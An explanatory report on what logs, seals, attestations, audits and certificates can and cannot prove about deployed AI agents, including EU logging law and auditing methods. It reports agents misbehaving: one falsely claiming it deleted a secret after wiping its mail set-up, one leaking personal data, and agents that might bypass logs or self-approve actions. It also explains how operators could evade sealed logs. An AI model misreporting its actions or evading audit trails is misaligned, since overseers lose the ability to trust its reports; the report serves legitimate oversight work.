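# What audit logs, attestations and certificates can and cannot show about how a deployed AI system behaves

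## What kinds of evidence are offered about a deployed AI system?

Companies that run AI systems often have to convince customers, regulators, insurers or courts that the systems behave as claimed. They offer four main kinds of evidence. Logs are records that software writes while the system runs. Attestations are statements that a computer's hardware signs about the software loaded on it. Audits are examinations of the system, or the company behind it, by outsiders. Certificates are a certifying body's statements that a product or organisation met a set of requirements. Each supports a narrower claim than "the system behaves well", and how much narrower depends on who produced the evidence, when, and which part of the system it covers.

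### The system behind the name

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. To use the model, the operator (the party that runs the system) adds written instructions (the system prompt), tools, filters and settings, and a serving program computes the answers. The deployed system is all of this together, as users or third parties encounter it. If the system can take actions through tools, such as sending email or changing files, it is an agent, and the software that runs it and passes on its tool calls is its harness.

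Two deployments of the same weights can behave quite differently. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the weights, S the scaffolding around them (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface, tools) and C the context of use, including the users and whoever oversees them. They give the example of two clinical assistants with identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first reply. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medication and allergies, and gives no recommendation until it has them. No test of the weights alone can distinguish the two. The argument depends on S and C varying, and in practice operators change both. The same scaffolding can also affect different models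 differently. When Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same prompt, written to help users check the answers, it raised one model's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's.

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its models had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the weights. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had made the product discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, and a new line in the system prompt had capped the length of replies. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API saw no change. Changing the prompt alone can have cruder effects. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames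 Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), Elon Musk's company xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for a run of replies about "white genocide" from its chatbot Grok in May 2025, and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

The serving program matters too, though usually less. Operators often store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and the altered file tends to keep the original's name (*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, 2026). Even when the file is unchanged, computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. Wu and Xu measured this effect in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), using 500 prompts and a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Running a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the model's most probable next token (a word or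 part of one) on 1.0% of prompts. Switching between two mathematically equivalent 16-bit implementations of attention, a central step of the computation, changed it on 8.0%. The changes clustered on prompts where two tokens were nearly tied, and one different token can affect all the text that follows.

Such differences can change test scores. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three small models under five serving frameworks with random sampling switched off. With two of the frameworks, one model's scores changed by about 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while another model's hardly changed. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to large commercial models. However, the causes, such as differences in how frameworks format the prompt, can also arise with larger models.

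### Logs and the seals on them

An agent's harness usually writes its log line by line during the run. One line might record that at 10:02 the agent called its email tool with a certain recipient and attachment. Engineers read logs to find faults. After an incident, investigators and auditors may have little other evidence. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) observes that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

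A log's value as evidence depends heavily on which party or component wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the log. Anyone who doubts the operator therefore has only a record written by the operator's own software.

What a log can show also depends on what it records. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, gives the example of an internal assistant that answers an employee's question about executive pay. A log of only the question and answer shows that the exchange took place, but not which files the assistant retrieved, whether the employee had any right to them, or whether an access check ran.

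Operators use two cryptographic tools to protect a log against later changes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. NIST, the US standards agency, expects it to be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or two inputs that produce the same hash. Someone who noted a file's hash in March can recompute it in June and see whether even one character has changed. In a hash chain, each log entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, so that hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), and editing entry eᵢ changes hᵢ and every later hash. The comparison only works if someone else holds an earlier hash, because an operator who controls the whole log could otherwise edit an entry and recompute the chain.

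A digital signature ties a file to a key holder. The signer computes the signature from the file with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, the signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also present the signature to a third party as evidence. All of this assumes that the private key has stayed private. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) notes that a valid signature can come from a compromised key and is no evidence that the signer was honest.

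A hash chain or signature on a record is a seal that protects the record's integrity, meaning that the record has not changed since it was written. Integrity is distinct from completeness, which means that the record includes every relevant event, and from accuracy, which means that what the record describes did happen.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that illustrates the difference between a record being unaltered, true and complete. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its local mail set-up instead and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. If the harness had sealed Ash's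 report immediately, the seal would verify because nobody had altered the report, but the report would still be false. If the log had also left out the wiping of the mail set-up, it would have been incomplete as well, and the seal would still verify.

A record can be incomplete without containing anything false. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model to send just one, but the saved record included neither the reply nor the rejection. Designers of sealed logs sometimes acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

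Completeness is also harder to test than integrity, because the tester needs to know what should be in the log. Brömme suggests measuring completeness as C = M/N, where N is the number of events that a policy or workflow requires and M is the number of those with a validated record. N has to come from a source other than the log, because otherwise a missing event drops out of both numbers and C stays at 1.

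### Attestations

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what is inside. Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro Enclaves are commercial examples. Demand for TEEs comes largely from cloud customers who run sensitive work on the provider's machines.

When software loads into a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. An attestation is a statement of that measurement, which the hardware signs on request. A hospital might ask for one before it sends patient records to a rented server, and compare the measurement with the hash of a program that its own engineers have reviewed. *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care*, an article on the security blog Unmitigated Risk,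 contrasts this with the line of text a web browser sends to identify itself as running on an iPhone, which anyone can forge. An attestation is harder to forge because the signing key is kept behind a protection boundary, but it is only as strong as that boundary. It identifies the code and does not show what answers the code will give.

The word "attestation" also has an older sense, which causes confusion. In the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, an attestation is a statement that a product or organisation has fulfilled specified requirements. Accountants use the word in a similar way for their reports. A person must reach a judgement before issuing such a statement, whereas a hardware attestation involves no judgement about quality. "Certificate" and "auditor's report" are clearer names for attestations in the older sense.

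### Audits and certificates

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone other than the team that built it. The auditor then writes a report for people who cannot examine it themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, investors, insurers and policymakers among these readers. British and American government institutes have carried out a simple form of outside assessment by testing new models before release, and developers have fixed safety problems that the tests found.

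Audits go out of date quickly because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. A conclusion that was correct at the time of the audit may mislead "within days or weeks", in the words of Brundage and colleagues. Audits done before release are also limited because nobody has yet put the system to real use. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made this objection in a comment cited in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency, NTIA.

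A certificate states that an assessment found the requirements were met. NTIA treats an independent evaluation as a prerequisite for one. The ISO definition quoted in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) covers "products, processes, systems or persons", so the thing certified need not be an AI system. A common example is a certificate under the ISO/IEC 27001 standard, which a certification body issues after assessing how a company manages information security. Customers' purchasing departments ask for it before signing a contract. Even a sound certificate of this kind does not show whether the company's chatbot gives good advice.

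### Four questions about one email

Disputes about a deployed system come down to four questions, in rising order of difficulty:

1. Which system is this?
2. Did a given procedure run?
3. What did the system do in this case?
4. What does it do in general, including in cases nobody has tested?

Suppose a law firm's agent emails a contract to an outside lawyer, and a client later asks whether the firm handled the document properly. An attestation and a set of hashes may let the firm show that the approved model, prompt and harness were loaded that morning. This evidence identifies the system, but it doesn't show whether the agent stopped for human approval before sending the contract, as the firm's rules require.

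A log entry might show that the approval step ran, but the client would still want to know what the step consisted of. Zhao constructs a case in which the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions had no confirmation for that email. Even a genuine approval does not show what was sent. The agent may have attached a different file from the one the person saw, or the email may never have gone out. To check this, the client needs a record of the email itself, preferably from a mail gateway that the agent does not control.

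The order reflects difficulty, not logical dependence. For example, a reliable gateway record can establish where an email went even if nobody can determine which model wrote it.

A record of how an agent handled past emails cannot establish how it will handle the next one. Tests help, but only for the cases they cover. Anthropic added a length cap to Claude Code's system prompt after several weeks of internal testing showed no visible loss of quality. A broader set of tests, run after complaints, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. With agents, a change of wording can be enough to change the behavior. In one trial by Shapira and colleagues, an agent refused a stranger's request for the social security number contained in an email. When asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number and the owner's bank details.

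## When can a record settle a claim about what an agent did?

Records can settle a claim about an agent's past actions only if those actions left records and the claim is precise enough to compare with them. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check. "A person approves every external email" is more specific, but it leaves open what counts as approval, what period it covers and whose records the auditor should read. Zhao sets out a method for turning such statements into checkable claims and proves which kinds of evidence an auditor needs.

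### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The idea comes from accountancy. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, a practitioner checks before accepting a job that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. An operator should likewise define a term such as "approval" before reading its own logs, because otherwise it can pick whichever definition the logs satisfy.

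Zhao's worked example is a firm whose document agent reads a folder, summarises it and emails documents. The records are constructed for teaching. Nobody ran an agent, so the case illustrates the reasoning and measures nothing. Three components write records. The agent keeps its own log. An authorization server issues permissions, known as grants, and logs each one. A mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, logs deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment. The firm's statement that a person approves every external email then becomes a claim with these parts:

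- Policy: P-7, version 3. Every email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out.
- Actions and period: emails with an attachment that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026.
- Records: the agent's log, the server's grant log and the gateway's delivery log.
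- Decision rule: one of three verdicts, on the conditions below.

The claim that every email in scope complied with the policy is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured all of those emails and that each one complied. It is contradicted if the records show that any email in scope broke the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's original sentence. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who expected more from the original sentence can now see the difference before signing a contract.

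### The March emails

If the auditor has only the agent's configuration, they can't settle the claim about March. The settings include an approval step and let the agent email any domain. They show what the agent was able to do, but they don't record what it sent.

With all three logs, the auditor can check individual emails. On 4 March the server logged that a user approved a grant at 10:02:11, the agent logged a send at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. All three entries have the same recipient and hash, so this email complied with P-7. But the claim covers the whole month, so it remains unsettled until the auditor has matched every other delivery to a grant.

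Two days later the agent emailed an attachment to press@example.net, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under a user's account, but no grant. The server's log is complete for the period when anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none for this email. The email therefore broke P-7, which contradicts the March claim. The user may well have approved the email by clicking "confirm", but P-7 requires a grant from the server. AIMS, a draft specification for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, likewise says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

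For another email, the agent's log records no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The remaining records don't show whether a person approved the email, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure and would not report a breach of P-7.

The last piece of evidence is the agent's sealed log, which has valid signatures and an intact hash chain. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a colleague may have used the account. The server holds no grant for the fourth email, so the agent broke P-7 unless a colleague sent it, in which case P-7 did not apply. A gateway record of which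 program sent each message could show whether the agent or a colleague sent it.

Nobody has yet measured how well auditors do with this method. Zhao outlines a suitable test, in which researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete fields or whole logs, re-sign what remains, and count the auditors' right and wrong verdicts.

### Two histories, one set of records

Zhao's proofs rest on a small formal model. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit an action, but it never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as the gateway, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records. The model also assumes that if an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account holder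 gave it.

In this model, a world is one full history of the period, including what happened and what each writer recorded. A decision rule takes the records and returns a verdict. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose the claim is true in world w₁ and false in world w₂, but the records R are the same in both, so that R(w₁) = R(w₂). The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". This is the same-records lemma, and its consequences are derived by finding pairs of worlds to which it applies.

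A log may not cover everything the agent did. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists emails a and b, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent nothing else, or it may also have sent c without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so the verdict on whether every email had a valid grant must be "undecidable". No log that the audited party writes alone can support a claim that there were no violations, however long it is and however good the entries look, because there could always be another violation that was not logged.

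The gateway's log distinguishes the two worlds, because it contains c in only one of them. In practice the auditor checks each log against the other. Looking up the agent's entries in the gateway's log tests whether the recorded emails went out, and looking up the gateway's entries in the agent's log tests whether the agent's log is missing any. Financial auditors do something similar when they ask a company's customers and banks to confirm transactions and then check the answers against the company's books.

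Authorization needs its own pair of worlds with identical records, one in which a person approved the email and one in which nobody did. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each email together with its recipient and attachment, and only the agent's chat window recorded the approval. The model assumes that the agent does not invent its own actions, but not that the approvals in its log are real. Both worlds are therefore possible, and again no sound rule can return "supported". An independent record that leaves out a detail has the same weakness. If the server logged that a person approved "an email to outside counsel" without the attachment's hash, the person may have approved a different file.

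An approval can be tied to these details without a separate click for every email. Zhao warns that constant requests may encourage people to approve without looking, and recommends approvals for a defined batch, which an auditor can still compare with each delivery. Even a precise approval does not show what the approver understood.

A seal cannot make up for missing entries. The agent's log has the same entries in the worlds with and without email c, so its hashes and signatures are the same, as is an outside party's copy of the latest hash. This limit applies to any sealing scheme that covers only what the audited party submits, and Dai and colleagues' experiments with real harnesses support this conclusion.

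### One exception is enough to contradict

The March claim is that every email in scope had a valid grant. One counterexample refutes it, while supporting it requires evidence that there were no counterexamples all month. In the model, the press email is a counterexample. It was delivered in every world with these records, because the gateway is accurate and the agent does not invent sends. It had no grant in any of those worlds, because the grant log is complete and does not list one. The claim is therefore false in all of them, whatever other evidence is missing.

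Supporting the claim and contradicting it require different complete records. To support it, the auditor needs a complete list of emails for March and a grant for each one. Gaps elsewhere in the grant log don't matter. An auditor trying to contradict the claim doesn't need the full list of emails, but does need a grant log with no gaps for the period when someone could have approved the offending email. This is why the auditor could reach a verdict on the press email but not on the email from the lost hour.

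Under this scheme, an operator that loses its grant log turns possible contradictions into undecidable verdicts, so careless record-keeping can protect it. Zhao leaves open whether missing records should ever count as a violation. The parties can settle this themselves by agreeing in advance that the operator has failed to show compliance unless the verdict is "supported". An undecidable verdict then counts against the operator, which was in a position to keep the records, and no one has to assert a breach that may not have happened.

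### Where the assumptions can fail

The corollaries give the minimum an auditor needs. Whether a real gateway and server are enough depends on how closely they match the model, and several of the model's assumptions are hard to meet.

Real agents sometimes report things that did not happen, as Ash did with the secret in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. If an agent's log can contain invented entries, an entry does not prove that an email went out, and the auditor has to find a record of the delivery at the gateway. The gateway has that record for the press email, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it rather than a person using the same account.

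The gateway also has to observe events for itself. In Zhao's case, it computes the hash from the attachment it delivers. If it copied the hash from the agent's request, its log would repeat any error in the agent's log, and agreement between the two would be little evidence that either was correct.

Whether records are independent enough depends on whom the auditor suspects. In the example, other teams in the same firm run the server and the gateway. That is adequate if the auditor suspects a faulty agent or a careless AI team. But a client who distrusts the whole firm still has only the firm's records, and an administrator with access to all three systems could alter them together. Brömme says, more generally, that evidence is weaker when the agents, the loggers and the signing keys are all in one trust domain. For organisations too small to divide these roles, Brömme suggests outside audit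 services or separately held keys.

An approval from a signed-in account may not come from the account holder. An agent working in a user's browser with the session open might approve a grant itself. P-7 excludes grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf, but the server's log would look the same as if the person had clicked. The order of events can also be uncertain. The approval on 4 March came four seconds before the delivery according to two different machines, so the order is only as reliable as their clocks. Brömme notes that an external timestamp establishes the latest time a record could have been created, but not when the event took place.

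The hardest assumption to check is that nothing bypasses the gateway. Suppose the agent also has a tool for calling web services and uses it to send a document through a webmail account. The gateway's log would be complete for traffic through the gateway, but it would look the same whether or not the agent had sent the document this way. Brömme lists measures that raise confidence, such as sequence counters, independent observers and lists of the events that each workflow should produce, but concludes that none of them can establish that no event occurred outside the monitored system. A "supported" verdict therefore also requires evidence that the agent had no other route at any point in March, such as the network rules in force that month.

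### A field that nobody recorded

A log can include every action and still not settle a claim, because every entry lacks the same necessary detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, from fidelity, the share of necessary fields preserved for those actions. For example, an auditor might need four fields to reconstruct a database query: the tool, the query, the data returned and the caller. A log that keeps only the tool's name for every query has a coverage of 1 and a fidelity of 0.25.

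Their central result concerns rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". If a field that the rule requires is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the rule is undecidable from that log. This follows directly from the definition, since deciding the rule requires all of its fields. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not deep mathematics, but it matters in practice because the missing field affects every rule that depends on it, and adding more entries in the same format does not help.

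The result holds only if "required" means that no verdict is possible without the field. If a rule requires approval for emails and allows them to go only to one law firm, a log that shows an email to a newspaper is enough to establish that the agent broke the rule, even if the log has no field for approvals. The auditor may also find the missing field in another writer's log, for example, if the gateway records a recipient that the agent's log omits.

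According to Zhao, the seven minimum audit fields in the AIMS draft include the action that the agent requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. If a firm recorded only these fields and had no gateway log, its records could not settle whether the agent had followed any rule about who may receive documents. Recording more need not slow the agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, which intercepts tool calls before they run and signs a record of the full arguments, the output and the policy decision. They report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, whereas a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. No choice of fields can settle whether an agent followed a rule such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer", because the answer depends on what a text means.

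### What EU law requires of logs

The EU AI Act makes logging compulsory for high-risk systems, but it asks for much less than the March claim would need. Being an agent does not make a system high-risk, since that depends on its use or on the product that contains it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able, throughout its lifetime, to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and the deployer's monitoring of its operation. (The provider puts the system on the market, and the deployer uses it.)

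The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result. Because input data is required only for matches, a log with the minimum contents cannot show how often the system failed to recognise someone who was in the database.

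Article 12 does not require a second writer, a seal or a test for missing entries, so a high-risk agent could comply with it and still leave a claim like the one about March impossible to settle.

Two other articles govern how long logs must be kept. Article 19, reprinted in the record-keeping guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), covers providers. Article 26, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, covers deployers. Both groups must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. If six months is the appropriate period, an auditor who begins work in January on a claim about the previous March may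 find that the operator has lawfully deleted the evidence.

None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept the wording of the three articles but postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of standards and of the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

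It also limits the logging duties in two ways. First, a system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If an operator revises an older system's prompts and models every few weeks, whether the rules apply will depend largely on which revisions count as significant. Second, for AI in products, the Commission may limit specific duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

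Two draft standards are meant to supply the technical detail. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what providers and deployers need for monitoring, according to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*. It refers to an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common logging capabilities and an information model for events. The European standard is intended to be harmonised under the AI Act, and a provider that followed it would then be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

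Neither prEN 18229-1 nor ISO/IEC 24970 was final in September 2026. The European standards bodies had sent out prEN 18229-1 for comment in May, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and listed it as "Under Approval" on 29 September. ISO/IEC 24970 had been in the approval stage as a final draft since 28 August. Zhao had no access to either text, and found that publicly available drafts from other bodies did not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao recommends that such guidance require a named second writer for every class of consequential action. Until it does, buyers have to ask for one in their contracts.

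## Does a sealed log show that the log is true?

Zhao notes that operators often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. A seal protects a log's integrity but not its accuracy or completeness. How much protection it gives depends on who else holds a copy of the hashes and how quickly each entry reaches permanent storage.

### Three entries in a chain

Suppose an agent's log has three entries. In e₁ the agent reads a contract, in e₂ it emails the contract to a newspaper, and in e₃ it deletes its draft. The log's hash chain starts from a fixed value h₀ and computes

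hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

for each entry, where ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. An auditor verifies the log by recomputing the hashes from h₀. The authorization service for agents in *aiAuthZ* (2026) does this automatically. It reports the first break in the chain and whether the cause is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous entry or an altered entry.

Suppose the operator wants the log to name a law firm instead of the newspaper. If it edits e₂ and leaves the hashes unchanged, h₂ no longer matches. If it also recomputes h₂ and h₃, the new chain verifies, and signatures don't prevent this if the operator holds the signing key. Others can detect the rewrite only if someone outside the operator's control kept a copy of the old h₃, known as a checkpoint.

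| What the operator does | Chain alone | Chain plus a checkpoint of the last hash |
|---|---|---|
| Edits e₂ and keeps the old hashes | Exposed | Exposed |
| Deletes e₂ and keeps the other entries and hashes | Exposed | Exposed |
| Edits e₂ and recomputes h₂ and h₃ | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Deletes e₃ and h₃ from the end | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Writes a false e₂ in the first place | Not exposed | Not exposed |
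| Never records the email | Not exposed | Not exposed |

In the last two rows, the hashes cover exactly what the harness wrote, so everything verifies. Zhao's proof that seals cannot establish completeness rests on the same fact. Some designers still claim that sealed logs can establish it. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, and states that an auditor with the log and its checkpoints can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. On completeness, chains and checkpoints can show only that no record has gone missing since it was sealed.

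A checkpoint also protects nothing that comes after it. If the outside party holds only h₂, the operator can still alter or drop e₃.

The choice of outside party also matters. *aiAuthZ* suggests locked storage that prevents overwriting, or a public log. *Mandato* sends its checkpoints to a timestamping service. If that service is "qualified" under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures and similar services, the law presumes that the checkpoints are intact. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, requires a witness to use a different signing key. The person checking the record must also have grounds to accept the witness as independent of the operator, because one party can control several keys.

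Much of this work began as a defence against intruders who break into an honest operator's machine and cover their traces. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* combines a hash chain with a key that changes after every entry. The logging machine and a separate trusted machine share a secret starting key, A₀. For entry j, the logging machine uses the key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code over the chain, then replaces the key with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry t finds only Aₜ₊₁ and cannot forge codes for earlier entries. The trusted machine can derive every key from A₀ and check the whole log.

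Schneier and Kelsey say their method can detect the deletion of log entries but cannot prevent it. Nor can it protect entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because from then on the machine "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants". The method also relies on the machine erasing its old keys, so an operator that planned from the start to rewrite its own log could do so by keeping them.

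### Short proofs from long logs

A long chain is awkward to check because an auditor has to follow it from an entry to the checkpoint to confirm that the entry belongs to the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that this might take 800 MB of data for a random entry in a log of 80 million entries. Their prototype used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of in a line, and needed 3 KB.

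The operator hashes each of the three entries above separately to get a₁, a₂ and a₃. It then computes b = H(a₁ ‖ a₂) and the root r = H(b ‖ a₃), and gives r to the outside party as the checkpoint. To prove that e₂ is in the log, the operator gives the auditor e₂ and the hashes a₁ and a₃, which form an inclusion proof. The auditor computes a₂ from e₂, then b, then r, and compares the result with the checkpoint. The auditor never sees e₁ or e₃, which helps if they contain another client's information.

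The length of the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries (*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, 2019), so doubling the entries adds only one hash. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Like the last hash of a chain, a Merkle root exposes changes to the log but not entries that were false or missing from the start.

An auditor with an old root and a new one also needs to know whether the new log still contains the old log. Crosby and Wallach's tree allows a second kind of short proof that it does. An operator that rolls its log back and continues it differently cannot produce this proof between a root from the abandoned branch and a root from the new one. It could still show each branch to a different auditor, so auditors have to exchange the roots they receive or read them from one public place. They also have to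 request the proofs and examine the log, or the tampering will go undetected.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees in public logs of website certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. According to IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a log issues signed timestamps, and anyone who has seen one can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log cannot supply the proof, the failure is evidence that the log is misbehaving. Some operators publish the measurements of their TEE software in similar logs.

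Certificate Transparency's log makes certificates visible, but it doesn't stop anyone from issuing one to the wrong party. Someone who knows better, such as the site's owner, has to notice the mistake. Crosby and Wallach likewise accept that a malicious client "could insert garbage" into their log. Their guarantee covers what happens to an entry after it goes in.

### Before an entry is safe

The harness composes each log entry in memory and passes it to the operating system, which may hold it in a buffer for a while before writing it to disk. If the power fails before the write, the entry is lost. When the machine restarts, the chain ends one entry earlier and still verifies, exactly as if someone had deleted e₃ and h₃. The log then has no record of the agent's email, even if the agent had already sent it.

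The remedy is to make the agent wait until the disk has confirmed the write. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much this slows a prototype that checks each request against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. On an Apple M4 Pro with four worker threads, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting for the disk, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited, it handled about 242 a second, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. Extra threads did not raise the maximum rate, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order.

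These figures come from one machine, and other disks will give different ones. 16 milliseconds hardly matter for a single agent that waits several seconds for each reply from its model. But about 1,200 agents sharing a log would use up the 242 writes a second if each took one action every five seconds.

Beshane's receipts show whether the record had reached the disk. A customer who keeps a receipt marked as durable can later ask the operator for the matching record and its inclusion proof. Without receipts or an outside witness, an operator could restore an older copy of the entire log, and the log would still pass every internal check. Beshane lists this among the attacks the prototype does not defend against.

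*Faster Yet Safer*, which describes a logging system for operating systems, points out that the delay between an event and the sealing of its log entry grows when the machine is busy. An attacker can therefore trigger a flood of events to lengthen the delay, gain full control of the machine, and alter the record of the break-in before the system seals it.

Checkpoints add a longer delay, since an operator that sends one out every hour can rewrite up to an hour of entries without detection. Schneier and Kelsey leave the interval to the designer, who sets it based on how often takeovers seem likely and how often the machine can contact a trusted machine.

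### Chains that verified over false records

Few agent systems even seal their logs. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and one of these computed a checksum over its log. The other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. Similarly, only two approaches in a survey by Nian and colleagues offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

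Language models read the sixteen frameworks for the audit and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second vendor also found no such record and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. Human annotators rechecked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

A hash chain would be the easiest protection to add, so Dai and colleagues added one to the coding agent aider, then made the harness write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left the model's reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a statement the model had never produced, saying that the agent had rerun the tests and all had passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs.

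This result was predictable from how hash chains work. The experiment confirms it in working software, but does not measure how often harnesses write false entries when nobody makes them do so.

SWE-agent omitted tool calls from its records without anyone staging the omission. Dai and colleagues ran the harness exactly as released, with GPT-5.5 as the model, and compared its records with a separate log of the model's traffic. They found that it drops replies containing several tool calls. Calls were missing from the records of 19 of the 28 runs, and 37 of the 412 calls the model sent (9%) did not appear. Of the missing calls, 21 were sent in replies with several calls, 14 included an argument that the harness rejects, and two remain unexplained.

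How often this happens depends on the model. Dai and colleagues' automatic checks flagged 15 of those 19 records, compared with 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. An operator could therefore end up with a less complete log by switching models without changing the harness. In the main comparison, the checks found that 33 of the 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, even though a hash chain would have verified for every one of them. SWE-agent produced 31 of the 33.

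### What readers notice

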